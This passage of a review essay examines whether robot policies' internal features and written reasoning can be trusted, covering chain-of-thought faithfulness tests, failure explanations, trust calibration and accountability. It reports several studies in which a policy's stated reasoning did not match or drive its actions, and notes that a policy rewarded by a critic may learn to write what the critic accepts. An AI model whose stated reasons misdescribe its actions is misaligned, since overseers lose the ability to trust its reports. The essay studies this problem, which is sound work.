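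Both models, π0.5 and GR00T, reacted strongly to opposite directions and to a missing instruction. They reacted much less to synonyms and general words, as they should. But they also reacted little to the name of an absent object, and a robot told to "pick up the trumpet" in a kitchen without a trumpet surely shouldn't carry on as before. π0.5 was slightly more sensitive to verbs and GR00T to nouns.

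The study compared the models' predictions with recorded demonstrations and ran no robots. It therefore shows that direction words affect the predicted movement, but it doesn't show that a robot told "right" would go right. The study also relied largely on a quick approximation. This agreed closely with the full calculation for GR00T (a correlation of 0.95) but was almost unrelated to it for π0.5 (0.09), so the layer-by-layer results for π0.5 are less reliable.

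Wulff and Cangelosi see their findings as compatible with those of Grant and colleagues, who asked whether a robot can succeed without the instruction. A robot may be able to succeed from the picture alone in most cases and still move slightly differently when the wording changes.

One of Wulff and Cangelosi's results also bears on the demand that robots group things as people do. Reversing a direction had some of the largest effects on GR00T's predicted movements, yet it barely changed how the model's internal states were arranged relative to one another. They suspect that "left" and "right" lie close together because the two words occur in similar contexts. Engineers who measure only the distances between internal states could therefore conclude that a robot treats the left plate and the right plate as alike, even though it would move quite differently for each.

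### Features named after what someone was looking for

All these studies depend on somebody naming a feature, and people tend to find the concepts they look for. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* counts a neuron as meaningful if at least 4 of its top 30 words follow a common pattern, so up to 26 may not fit the name. The researchers acknowledge that their method can group neurons for "slow and careful" with neurons for "slow and stuck", which an engineer would want to keep apart. They also acknowledge that a neuron's meaning can change from one model or task to another.

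Grant and colleagues searched for features that were more active in tasks involving a given concept than in other tasks. They report that the best feature for each of several concepts identified the right tasks with 100% accuracy. But only one of the ten tasks counted as a positive example of the concept they call "interact", so a feature that responded to anything peculiar to that task, such as its background, would also have scored 100%. The search had thousands of features to choose from, so it very likely included at least one like this.

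Removing a feature can show that it has little effect on the robot's behaviour, even if it matches a human concept. In one set of π0.5 tasks, Grant and colleagues removed features selected for matching a concept, and success stayed at 93%. Removing features selected for tracking the robot's motor commands cut success by 14 percentage points. The robot could do without the features that best matched human concepts, at least when they were removed one at a time. But the network may have stored the same concept in several places, in which case removing one copy would make no difference.

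The search can also miss useful features. One of the two features that raised the bowl in Jin and colleagues' experiment came from their randomly chosen comparison group. Its activity had not distinguished it from other features, and the researchers found its effect only because they measured how high the bowl went. They say the meaning of individual features remains unclear.

Engineers can guard against this bias by writing down a rival name before testing and then separating the two, as with friction and light for the rubber duck. If a feature might mean "interact" or "the kitchen with the microwave", they can have the robot do the same action in another kitchen. Lei and colleagues' results show why such tests have to be specific. A direction that helped π0.5 put a can of alphabet soup in a basket after other items had moved made it worse at the same job in a changed setting. The robot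 had been confusing the soup with butter in the first case and with salad dressing in the second. If the direction had been tested only in the first case, "finds the soup" would have seemed a good name for it.

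## When a robot states its reasons in words

Engineers wouldn't have to guess what a robot's features stand for if the robot wrote down its reasons in ordinary language. Some current policies appear to do this. Before moving, they write a few sentences about what is in view, what the task requires and what to do next. Researchers call this embodied chain-of-thought, after the step-by-step text that language models write before answering a question.

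*Fast ECoT* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which the text always has the same parts. The policy rephrases the task, writes a plan, picks the current sub-task, describes the next movement, lists the objects in view, and then outputs an action. Every part is written in concepts people understand, but the text explains the action only if it helped produce that action.

### How a policy learns to write reasons

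Recordings of robot demonstrations usually come with a single instruction and no reasoning, so researchers have to add the reasoning afterwards. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, gave videos of demonstrations to Google's model Gemini, which divided each one into sub-tasks and wrote a one-sentence plan for each. After checking the plans by hand, the researchers trained π0, the predecessor of π0.5, to minimise

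loss = 0.5 × text loss + 0.5 × action loss

The text loss is low when the network gives Gemini's plan a high probability, given the camera image, the instruction and the previous plan. The action loss is low when it predicts the demonstrated movements well from the image, the instruction and the current plan.

This sum doesn't force the movements to depend on the plan. If the image and the instruction already show what the person did next, the network can predict the movements from them and ignore the plan without penalty. It can still learn to write good plans, because the text loss rewards that separately.

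The reasons in the training data may not be anyone's actual reasons. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, trained a driving policy on post hoc explanations that Gemini wrote for recorded drives. Gemini received the view from the car with the car's path over the next six seconds drawn in, a plot of the path from above, and a chart of the speed. It had to explain the manoeuvre as a response to the scene, without mentioning the path or the chart.

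Speeding up a robot can further weaken the link between its text and its actions. In Duan and colleagues' simulated tests, the original policy took about 5 seconds per step, mostly to write text. Their fastest version updates the text in the background and acts without waiting for it, which cut the time to 0.7 seconds and raised average success from 70.3% to 77.5%. This works because the text changes slowly. The plan, for example, changed by only 8.4% from one step to the next. But a person watching the screen may be reading a newer sentence than the one the network used for the current movement.

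### Functional and faithful reasoning

Foutter and colleagues distinguish two things that people want from a robot's stated reasoning. The reasoning is functional if it improves what the robot does, and faithful if it reflects how the policy chose its action.

Reasoning can help a robot act even if people can't read it. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) argue in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* that one sentence of a plan covers many short bursts of movement, so it has little bearing on the movement the robot needs now. Their policy reasons in lists of numbers instead, and training rewards it when a second copy of the network can use the same numbers to predict actions. On two real robots, this raised average success on sub-tasks by 40.4% and 26.3% compared with π0.5.

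Foutter and colleagues distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. Behavioural faithfulness means that the policy's text matches the scene and the policy's actions, which an observer can check without changing anything. Mechanistic faithfulness means that the text helped cause the action, so overwriting part of the text changes everything that follows from that part.

Their driving policy writes a description of the scene (z₁), a justification (z₂) and a pair of labels for the manoeuvre (z₃), such as "yield" and "lane keeping". It then outputs a path a, consisting of 24 positions over the next six seconds. In a mechanistically faithful policy, each of these would depend only on the one before it:

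p(text, a | image) = p(z₁ | image) × p(z₂ | z₁) × p(z₃ | z₂) × p(a | z₃)

If someone replaced "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car would have to turn right, because the image could affect the path only through those words.

Taken literally, this requirement is too strict for a usable car. The label "turn right" doesn't include the position of the kerb, so a car that planned its path from the label alone would soon leave the road. A more reasonable requirement would be that the text determines which manoeuvre the car makes and the image determines the exact path.

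### Removing the fallen tree

Foutter and colleagues give the example of a fallen tree that blocks the car's lane. The policy recognises that the next lane is clear and that the dashed centre line allows the car to cross, and the car changes lanes. If these are the real reasons, the car should continue straight when someone removes the tree from the picture.

This test can expose a false explanation. Suppose the car changes lanes only because most drivers in the training data did so on that stretch of road. It will then change lanes without the tree too. But removing the tree can't show that the car acted on its text, as we can see by comparing three imaginary cars:

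| What determines the manoeuvre | Tree in the picture | Tree removed | Tree in the picture, text changed to "my lane is clear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text | Changes lanes | Goes straight | Goes straight |
| The picture, without the text | Changes lanes | Goes straight | Changes lanes |
| Habit on that stretch | Changes lanes | Changes lanes | Changes lanes |

We can tell the car that acts on its text from the one that acts on the picture only by changing the text. The last column also shows a drawback of mechanistic faithfulness, since the car that acts on its text drives into the tree when the text is wrong.

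Foutter and colleagues consider it impractical to train a policy for mechanistic faithfulness directly, so they check for consistency instead. They compare the scene description with the image, the justification with the scene, the labels with the justification, and the path with both the labels and the justification. The output counts as consistent only if it passes all five comparisons.

A robot's stated reasons can be faithful only if they are consistent with its actions, as long as the words mean the same thing to the policy as they do to us. If a car writes that it will slow down and then accelerates, something other than that sentence must have set its speed. But consistency doesn't prove faithfulness. The car that acts on the picture would pass all five comparisons if it also wrote its text from that picture, because the text and the action can agree without one affecting the other.

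A faithful explanation may not have to match the scene. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Nvidia's driving policy Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it should nudge left because a stopped vehicle was blocking the right side of the lane. There was no such vehicle. If the imagined vehicle did make the car move left, the explanation was faithful to the policy even though it was wrong about the road, and an engineer would want to see it.

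### Rewarding a policy for consistency

Foutter and colleagues first asked whether better driving goes with better reasoning. They compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 driving samples. One had learned from annotated demonstrations, and the other had also practised by trial and error to improve its paths. An annotator saw the image and each version's written reasoning, and judged whether the two texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers separately measured which version's path was closer to the human driver's.

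The extra training often improved the path even when the text stayed the same or got worse, but sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the text improved too. The researchers therefore call the link between the text and the path weak and inconclusive. Their comparison doesn't rule out an effect of the text, because the extra training may have made the model better at carrying out the same stated plan.

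They then trained a critic, called Pinocchio, to detect inconsistencies. They used 40,000 driving examples, some of which they had made inconsistent, for instance by swapping in a justification from another drive. Gemini labelled each comparison as consistent or inconsistent. On a sample of 100, its labels matched the majority label from four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the comparison. On 250 new examples, the critic's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to consistent and inconsistent cases, was 87%.

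Finally, the researchers used the critic's verdicts as a reward. All the policies below started from the same version, which had been trained on demonstrations. The researchers then trained them on about 100,000 American driving scenes and tested them on about 20,000 German ones.

| What the extra training rewarded | Fully consistent outputs | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
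| Accurate path | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Agreement with the annotated reasoning | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
| Path that fits its own text better than other text | 43.9% | 4.20 m |
| Accurate path and approval by the critic | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

The paper's reported faithfulness gains of 4% and 18% are percentage-point differences between a score of 61.4% and scores of 57.5% and 43.4%. Gaining the critic's approval lowered accuracy only slightly, but almost four in ten outputs still contained an inconsistency. Gemini also scored these results, so the policy may partly have learned to write what Gemini accepts.

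The reward closest to mechanistic faithfulness was high when the policy assigned its path a higher probability given its own text than given text supporting a different manoeuvre. Yet the policy trained with this reward was barely more consistent than the one rewarded only for accuracy. Either the reward failed to make the path depend on the text, or a policy whose path depends on its text can still write inconsistent text.

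The researchers also ran a version of the fallen-tree test in reverse. They had Gemini add a hazard, such as a fire, a vehicle on the wrong side of the road or a fallen cyclist, to each of 66 German scenes. Gemini then judged whether the text and the path each responded properly to the hazard, and whether all three fitted together. The policy trained with the critic got full marks for this overall fit in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. This is the paper's 1.6-fold improvement, but it amounts to about five scenes against three, too few to rule out chance.

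When scored separately, the policy's path was a proper response in 31.8% of scenes, but its text was in only 18.2%. So in at least nine of the 66 scenes, the car reacted sensibly to a hazard even though its text either didn't identify the hazard clearly or didn't give a suitable plan for it. The car's reaction in those scenes probably didn't come from the text.

All these results concern behavioural faithfulness. Adding a hazard is a stronger test than checking for agreement, but it changes the image, and the policy still writes its own text. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a fully consistent policy could still compute its actions without using the reasoning.

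### Tests that interfere with the text

Duan and colleagues interrupted the reasoning to see how much the action depended on it. They made the policy act after only the first i parts of its text and measured how far this early action A_i was from the action A it took after the full text:

score = |A_i − A|, added up over all the numbers in the action

A large difference suggests that the missing parts matter. If the full text leads the arm to move 3 cm right and 1 cm down, and the plan alone leads it to move 1 cm right and 1 cm down, the score is 2. The score was notably low when the policy had written nothing, although it should normally be highest then because all the reasoning is missing. The policy could therefore choose nearly the same action without any reasoning. The researchers suggest this is because they started from OpenVLA, which had already learned to act without writing.

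The test can also overstate how much the reasoning matters. Half-finished text is an unusual input and may change the robot's action for that reason alone. Even if the reasoning does affect the action, that doesn't show that the action depends on what the words mean.

To test that, Karnik and colleagues replaced the text that a robot-arm policy called DeepThinkVLA had written. In 100 simulated attempts, the policy succeeded 86% of the time with its own text, 89% with correct text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. Reversing the stated action, for example by changing "grasp" to "release", also gave 91%. None of the differences was statistically significant. The edits did change 19% to 27% of the gripper commands, but not in the direction the new words implied.

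The policy's statements also predicted its gripper's movements poorly. In a larger set of attempts, when it wrote that it would grasp or release something, the gripper moved accordingly 9% of the time, moved the opposite way 15% of the time, and hardly moved in the rest. Some of the cases with little movement may not be errors, since an arm can need several bursts of movement to reach an object before grasping it, but the opposite movements are harder to explain this way.

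However, text can steer the same policy when nothing else indicates the goal. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepThinkVLA on ten simulated tasks that share one scene, so the policy could not infer the goal from what it saw. When the instruction named the wrong object, the policy completed the intended task in 11.5% of attempts. Adding the reasoning it would have generated for the right instruction raised this to 59.3%, with improvement on all ten tasks. The paper also cites the study that introduced embodied chain-of-thought, in which rewriting the reasoning text according to a person's feedback raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%.

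These results are compatible with those of Karnik and colleagues, because the instructions in their tests were correct and the written reasoning had little to add. Robots that don't write reasoning use instructions in much the same way, relying on them most when the scene allows more than one goal.

Alpamayo 1.5 responded to its text more consistently than DeepThinkVLA. In one scene, it approached a yellow left-turn arrow, but it wrote that the light for traffic going straight was green, and planned to accelerate. When the researchers substituted text about the arrow, the planned path slowed to a stop, and its error fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres. They also trained a separate model to steer Alpamayo towards correct text as it wrote. In 300 difficult simulated drives, this cut the collision rate from 15.3% to 10.7%. The text evidently influences Alpamayo's driving, though not reliably. In one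 of Foutter and colleagues' altered scenes, Alpamayo wrote that it would yield to a cyclist, then steered without slowing down.

Wu and colleagues measure the gap between a robot's stated plan and the physical outcome. A robot might plan to pick up the soup but come back with the cream cheese. In familiar tasks, their policy's plans were always correct when they trained it on their smallest dataset, and most failures came from carrying them out. To address these failures, they generate ten possible sequences of movements, simulate the result of each, and have another model, GPT-4o, check the results against the plan. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

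This gap shows whether people can rely on the plan as a forecast, but not whether the plan produced the movement. If a robot reaches for the soup because of its plan and then drops the soup, its explanation is faithful even though the outcome doesn't match. The proposed remedy makes the plan a cause of what the robot does, because the plan determines which sequence passes the check. But if all ten sequences end with the cream cheese, the check can't produce one that ends with the soup.

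### Predictions instead of sentences

A robot can also report on its work in numbers. Lou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *LM-X*, trained a VLA to output three signals along with its movements:

- Progress is an estimate of how close the task is to completion. In training, every remaining step counts as −1 and a failed ending adds a large penalty, so the value rises towards zero as a successful attempt nears its end.
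- The next event is a prediction of the movements up to the next milestone, such as closing the gripper on an object. People verified the milestones in the training data.
- Uncertainty is an estimate of how far the current movement may be from the right one.

The training data included more than 20,000 hours of robot recordings, over 1,000 of which showed failures. On seven real tasks, the progress signal had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with true progress, where 1 means it put every moment in the right order. The signal did more than track time, since in a sorting task it dropped when the robot turned away from a yellow object without picking it up. An alarm based on sudden rises in uncertainty went off an average of 1.54 seconds before a failure, at a setting that gave a false alarm in 10% of successful attempts.

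The signals also seem to improve the policy's performance. In a smaller simulated study, a policy trained with all three signals from the start succeeded 79.6% of the time, compared with 72.8% for one that learned them later and 63.6% for one trained only on actions.

Lou and colleagues present the signals as part of how the robot controls itself, not as a description produced afterward, but this is only partly true of the robots they tested. On four of the seven real tasks, the part that generates movements didn't receive the event prediction. None of the robots used the uncertainty estimate to choose its movements. The researchers also acknowledge that finding the cause of an error would take interventions, and leave tests of faithfulness to future work.

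Even a signal that affects the robot's movement may not explain it. Suppose a user asks the drinks robot why it is going to the pantry, and it displays "40% complete". The figure may be accurate, and the robot may be using it, but it would fit a trip to the refrigerator equally well. LM-X estimates progress from the camera images and the instruction alone, so a separate network that doesn't control the robot could produce the same figure from the same inputs. The uncertainty signal can show the user when to step in, but it doesn't explain why the robot is going to the pantry either.

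The next-event prediction is closer to an explanation. If it shows the gripper closing on a can in the pantry, the user can see what the robot is doing and, if the prediction guides the arm, the purpose of the movement. The user still can't tell from it that there is no cold drink in the refrigerator.

An engineer could use the robot's predicted movements to diagnose a failure. Lou and colleagues suggest that if the predicted movements lead to the wrong object, the robot has probably chosen the wrong sub-goal. If they lead to the right object but the arm goes elsewhere, the fault is probably in the execution. The engineer could check this by replacing the prediction with one for a different object and seeing whether the arm follows.

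## The case from teaching, teamwork and trust

Checking whether a robot's explanation is true takes a lot of work, so anyone who requires explanations should be able to say what they are for. Apart from safety and legal duties, roboticists have mainly argued that people need explanations to teach robots, help them when they fail, and know how far to trust them.

### Teaching and shared concepts

Hristov and colleagues want a teacher to be able to pass on knowledge about the world, not only movements for the robot to copy. They think this requires the robot to represent structure in much the same way as people do, which would give the two common ground. The term comes from research on conversation, including work by the psychologist Herbert Clark, whom they cite. It means roughly what people in a conversation know and know that they share. Spelled out, the argument seems to be:

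1. A person can teach a robot by referring to things only if the two pick out the same things. "Put the orbs over there" fails if the robot takes "orbs" to include juggling balls.
2. They will pick out the same things only if the robot's concepts are like the teacher's.
3. So a robot that learns from people should have concepts like theirs.

The second premise is doubtful, because a robot could keep its own concepts and translate. Two people can agree about the temperature of a room even if one thinks in Celsius and the other in Fahrenheit. Similarly, the coffee robot's two numbers each mixed the cup's tilt with its distance from the laptop, but they were equal whenever the cup was level. If the owner says "keep the cup level", a program can translate this as "keep the two numbers equal", and the robot can obey even though the owner understands neither number.

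But translation can't recover a distinction that the robot's representation has discarded. If the coffee robot kept only its first number, it couldn't always tell a tilted cup from a level one, so no program could translate "level".

A translation can also fail on new cases, for example if the program takes "orb" to mean "shiny thing". But a robot that learned its own concept of an orb from the same labels could make the same mistake.

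A more serious difficulty is that people's concepts shift with the situation. A cup 10 cm from a laptop is too close if the cup is full, but not if it is empty. Lynn, a scientist at Charles River Analytics, lists "situated categorization" among the features of human concepts that AI systems would need to reproduce. Lynn expects the problem of common ground to shift from the transparency of the interface to "concept congruency", or how well the concepts themselves match. The dependence of concepts on the situation counts against a fixed formula, but a translation could take the situation as another input.

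The second premise is therefore too strong. The robot has to preserve the distinctions its teacher makes and connect them to the teacher's words. It also needs human-like groupings to extend a lesson to new cases, but these don't have to be in its latent space if they are in a translation of it.

The argument gives less support to the requirement that the factors of variation be understandable, because a teacher doesn't normally look at the robot's dimensions. Hristov and colleagues also want the factors to be understandable so that a robot can say what it doesn't know in terms the teacher understands, for example that it recognises a juggling ball but not its colour. The robot has to report colour and type separately to do this, but it could still calculate both from mixed dimensions.

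COGLE (Common Ground Learning and Explanation), the project that partly funded their paper, seems to have allowed for translation between what a machine learns and the concepts people use. According to Intelligence Community News' *PARC to develop Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) science for DARPA*, the plan was to establish common ground between people's concepts and the abilities a machine had learned, and then show users what the machine had learned.

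Shared concepts may not be enough for common ground. For example, a user can have the same concept of a rock as the robot and still not know why it drove past one. *Autonomy and Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction* describes a two-year observational study of people working with a remote robot, in which the causes of disruptions to common ground changed with how autonomous the robot was.

### Helping a robot that has stopped

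The argument from teamwork is that a robot should tell people why it stopped if they can help it better when they know the reason. Robots sometimes fail in ways they can't fix themselves, and the nearest person will often be a resident or a warehouse worker, not an engineer.

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested whether such knowledge helps. Their simulated Fetch robot had to move an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter, and it failed for one of six reasons. Some causes were visible, such as a missing object, and others were internal, such as a controller error. Participants had to identify the cause and suggest a fix, first for six failures without explanations and then for 12 more. In the second part, one group still got no explanations and four groups each got a different kind. For example, when an object was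 hidden, the simplest explanation was that the robot couldn't find it. The others added the reason, the last step the robot had completed, or both.

The researchers recruited 80 people online and excluded ten who made no mistakes in the first part. Among the remaining 70, explanations that gave the reason improved people's ability to identify the cause significantly more than no explanation did, and more than explanations without the reason. If the five groups were about equal in size, the reported statistics imply gaps of roughly 1.2 and 0.8 standard deviations, which are large.

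The evidence about fixes is weaker. People who heard the reason did better than those who got no explanation, but neither including the reason nor including the last completed step had a statistically significant overall effect on fixes. Explanations with both were especially useful for internal failures, where people can't see the cause.

In a second experiment, with 41 people and an office scene, a neural network wrote the explanations from data about the robot's state. Ten versions of the network produced exactly the right sentence 82% of the time on average, and the researchers used the best version. Its explanations clearly helped people identify causes, but their advantage for fixes narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Das and colleagues conclude that the network's explanations were as effective as hand-written ones. They found no significant difference between the two, but with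 only 12 to 15 people per group, they could have missed a fairly big one.

A robot may not need to explain anything if it can ask for what it needs, as in "please move the milk closer". Das and colleagues cite research by Knepper and others in which requests for help succeeded when they were specific and told people what to do. They answer that a robot may not know the remedy. But in their experiment each cause had exactly one remedy, so a robot that could name the cause could have looked up the remedy and asked for it.

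An explanation should be more useful than a request when the person knows something the robot doesn't. Someone who hears that the milk is out of reach might move it, fetch another carton from the refrigerator, or decide to have their coffee black. The experiment didn't include choices like these, so it shows that reasons help people diagnose a failure, but not that reasons work better than a good request.

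A wrong reason could be worse than none. The network sometimes gave distance as the reason when the object was hidden. A user who believed this might push the milk closer but leave it behind the same cereal box.

More recent work has focused on giving the correct reason. In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) gave a home robot a separate explainer for each of five parts, including its planner and its navigation system. When a part fails, a selector passes the user's question to that part's explainer. Across 180 combinations of situations and questions, this system was significantly better than two simpler ones at naming the root cause and leaving out false information. The researchers scored the explanations but did not test whether they enabled anyone to help the robot.

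HEXAR also depends on the robot having separate parts that keep records. The navigation explainer, for example, reads the navigation software's log. A VLA that turns images directly into movements has no such log, so engineers have to find the cause of a failure by experiment.

DARPA's explainable-AI programme produced much broader evidence, though not mainly about robots. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek summarises user studies with about 12,700 participants, 10,800 of whom took part unsupervised. Explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, but the effort of interpreting them could make people perform worse. Turek gives no effect sizes, but the findings fit Das and colleagues' result that their explanations were most valuable when the cause was invisible.

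Teamwork is therefore a reason for robots to give true answers to why-questions, in words a helper understands. A program outside the policy can provide these answers, so neither of the 2018 requirements follows directly. The argument comes closer to supporting them when the representation itself caused the failure. If the sorting arm puts a matt orb among the juggling balls because it groups objects by shine, the teacher needs to know this, or they may repeat the same demonstration with the same shiny orbs. A readable dimension could show the teacher this, but so could an engineer's test with matt and shiny objects.

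### When trust is appropriate

DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call for research that Hristov and colleagues cited, aims to help users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. One intended user is a test operator who has to decide how to use a new autonomous system in future missions. The argument is that people should rely on a robot only where it is reliable, and that they can learn where that is from explanations.

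The last step is the weakest, because an explanation could make people trust good and bad robots equally. Suppose one robot opens 90% of bottles and another opens 50%, and people estimate each robot's success rate. The estimates in this table are invented:

| | Estimate for the 90% robot | Estimate for the 50% robot | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 70% | 20 points |
| Explanation that only sounds convincing | 80% | 80% | 20 points |
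| Explanation that reveals weaknesses | 88% | 55% | 3.5 points |

The convincing explanation raises trust by 10 points without making that trust more accurate. The explanation that reveals weaknesses barely changes average trust, but it helps people tell which robots are more reliable. Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches a robot's reliability. A study that measures only whether trust went up can't detect calibration.

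Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, ran one of the best-known experiments on robot explanations and trust. Their robot learned to open medicine bottles from 64 demonstrations by people wearing a glove with force sensors. Some bottles had safety caps that must be pushed or pinched, and these forces are hard to see on video. A symbolic planner learned the orders in which actions such as grasping, pushing and twisting usually occur, and a neural network predicted the next action from the forces on the gripper. The robot chose the action that was most probable given both models.

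The robot tried each of five bottles 31 times. The combined system did best on every bottle, and overall it was significantly better than the planner or the touch network alone. Those two didn't differ significantly from each other.

The researchers then showed 150 students two videos of the robot, one in which it opened a bottle and one in which it failed to open the same bottle. Four of the five groups also got an explanation. They saw the planner's steps as the robot worked, a display of the forces on its gripper, both of these, or a written summary at the end. The students rated from 0 to 100 how far they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. They then watched a new video without explanations and repeatedly predicted the robot's next action from eight options. Edmonds and colleagues report these averages:

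| Explanation | Trust rating | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Written summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |
| Forces | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Planner's steps | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Planner's steps and forces | 82.6 | 64.4% |

Showing people the planner's steps accounted for almost all the gain in trust. Showing the forces as well made little difference, although the robot needed touch to perform at its best. The researchers conclude that the parts of a robot that most increase trust may not be the ones that contribute most to its performance.

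The robot's reliability can't explain the differences in trust between groups, since every group saw the same success and the same failure. Displaying the planner's steps raised the average trust rating by about 10 points. That made people's trust less accurate if the robot really opened that bottle half the time, as in the videos, but more accurate if it succeeded 90% of the time. The researchers didn't compare the ratings with the robot's success rate. They suggest that the display made the robot seem to make rational decisions, but a less reliable robot could give the same impression.

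But fluency alone doesn't explain the students' trust, because the written summary was easy to read and didn't raise it. Students who had seen the planner's steps also predicted the robot's actions better after the display was gone, so they had learned something about how it worked. The prediction result is the stronger of the two. With five groups there are ten possible comparisons, and after a strict correction for that many, the two largest gains in prediction would remain statistically significant, but the gains in trust would not.

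Edmonds and colleagues treat correct prediction as a second measure of trust, but someone can predict a robot's actions well and still have good reason not to trust it. The new video also showed a successful attempt, so the students never had to predict a failure. To trust a robot appropriately, they would need to know which bottles it can't open.

A single rating may be a poor measure of lasting trust. In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) had people supervise a robot while doing another task. Explanations affected trust at first, but the effect disappeared after several trials. People's survey answers didn't reflect these changes in their trust, which suggests that researchers should also measure what people do.

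Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, compared automatically generated explanations meant to calibrate people's trust in a robot. They note earlier findings that hand-written explanations can help maintain trust in an imperfect robot, which is a benefit only if the robot still deserves that trust. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, also list appropriate trust as something to measure, along with satisfaction, understanding and task performance.

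Studies of trust calibration with current robots seem to be scarce. Love and colleagues measured whether explanations were true, but not how they affected trust. A direct test would be to give people two VLAs with different success rates and check whether explanations lead them to intervene more often with the worse one.

People can also learn how reliable a robot is from its record, without an explanation. The record may be the best guide if the robot will keep doing the same job in the same place. An explanation is more useful when conditions change. An operator who knows that a robot arm reaches for the cup's usual place can expect it to fail when someone moves the cup, even if it has succeeded a thousand times.

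To trust a robot appropriately, people therefore need evidence about what its policy bases its actions on. For an expert, this is close to requiring that the model's factors be understandable, though each factor doesn't need its own dimension. The argument gives little direct support for requiring robots to group objects as people do, but an operator who wrongly assumes that a robot does so will be overconfident.

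### Does an explainable robot perform worse?

If explanations make robots less capable, the benefits for teaching, teamwork and trust may not outweigh the loss. DARPA's call described an "inherent tension" between a model's performance and its explainability. Early AI systems reasoned with readable symbols and could show their steps, but they were expensive to build and worked poorly in the real world. Deep learning worked much better but was harder to explain. DARPA funded 11 teams to build methods that offered better combinations of performance and explainability, and another team to study the psychology of explanation.

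Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. A black box is a model that is secret or too complicated for anyone to follow. Rudin pointed out that DARPA's graph of the trade-off had no units on its axes and didn't come from data. Gunning and Aha call the graph "notional", though they still think accuracy and interpretability seem to be in tension.

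Rudin also cited a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, in which different algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to interpret the results helped the team more than switching algorithms, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Her example from criminal justice was a model with three rules about age and past crimes, which predicted new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system that uses more than 130 factors. A later paper, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), repeats that there is no scientific evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but adds that making a model very small almost always reduces its accuracy.

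These examples don't transfer easily to robots. Rudin says the claim is strongest for structured data with naturally meaningful features, such as age and number of past crimes, which a judge already understands. A single pixel from a robot's camera means almost nothing to anyone, so the robot first has to compute something meaningful from the pixels, and people find that computation hard to understand. For computer vision, Rudin makes the more modest claim that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

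Some evidence from robotics supports this modest claim. Edmonds and colleagues' robot opened more bottles with a readable planner and a touch network than with the touch network alone. Love and colleagues cite research in which robots searching for objects did better in the real world with separate modules than with a single network, although single networks can do well in simulation. Explanation tools can also improve a model directly. Turek reports that a method developed to explain image classifiers raised their accuracy by 1.4 to 2.7 percentage points on pictures of birds, dogs and aircraft.

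On the other side, *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), by one of DARPA's teams, reports that many high-performing agents were brittle and hard to explain. The success of VLAs also fits DARPA's premise, but it doesn't show that readable policies must do worse, because companies haven't put comparable money and data into building them. Rudin argues that researchers don't try to build them partly because they believe in the trade-off.

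How much a robot's performance suffers probably depends on how much of the robot has to be readable. A person can't follow every calculation in a network that handles camera images, and a network small enough to follow would almost certainly be worse at the job. Reserving a few dimensions for a teacher's concepts restricts the network much less. Researchers could measure any loss in performance by training two VLAs on the same demonstrations, one with reserved dimensions and one without, and comparing their success rates on new objects.

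## The case from safety and accountability

The argument from accountability is that the people a robot harms, and those who certify it or investigate its accidents, are owed an account of its behaviour, even if the account doesn't make the robot better at its job. A teacher or an operator usually chooses to work with a robot, but a technician whose hand is hit by the sorting arm may have had no say in it.

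### Who is owed an account

In *2.8 Explainability*, which gives guidance on self-driving cars, Omeiza and Kunze describe accountability as the ability to determine whether a system's decision met the required standards, and to hold someone responsible if it didn't. This requires knowing what the system did and at least roughly why, so if that information exists only inside a robot, someone has to extract it.

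In *Transparent, Explainable, and Accountable AI for Robotics*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) held that people have the same reasons for wanting to understand an automated system whether or not it has a body, and they warned against laws that treat robots separately from systems without bodies. For example, a security robot and a predictive policing program both use automated processing to identify threats for the sake of public safety.

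They also showed how a law could exclude robots without mentioning them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information" about the logic of certain automated decisions, but only if the decision is "based solely on automated processing" and has legal or similarly significant effects. Engineers are reluctant to let robots operate without human supervision in risky areas such as transport. A supervised robot's decisions may not count as solely automated, so supervision meant to make the robot safer could make it less accountable. The law's only two examples of significant effects were online credit applications and online recruiting, which left it unclear whether a robot's behaviour could have such effects.

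The EU's Court of Justice has since narrowed the gap. It held in 2023 that a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, and in 2025 that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. But both cases concerned creditworthiness. A robot arm that hits a technician hasn't made a decision about the technician's personal data, so the comparison between robots and decision software becomes weaker here.

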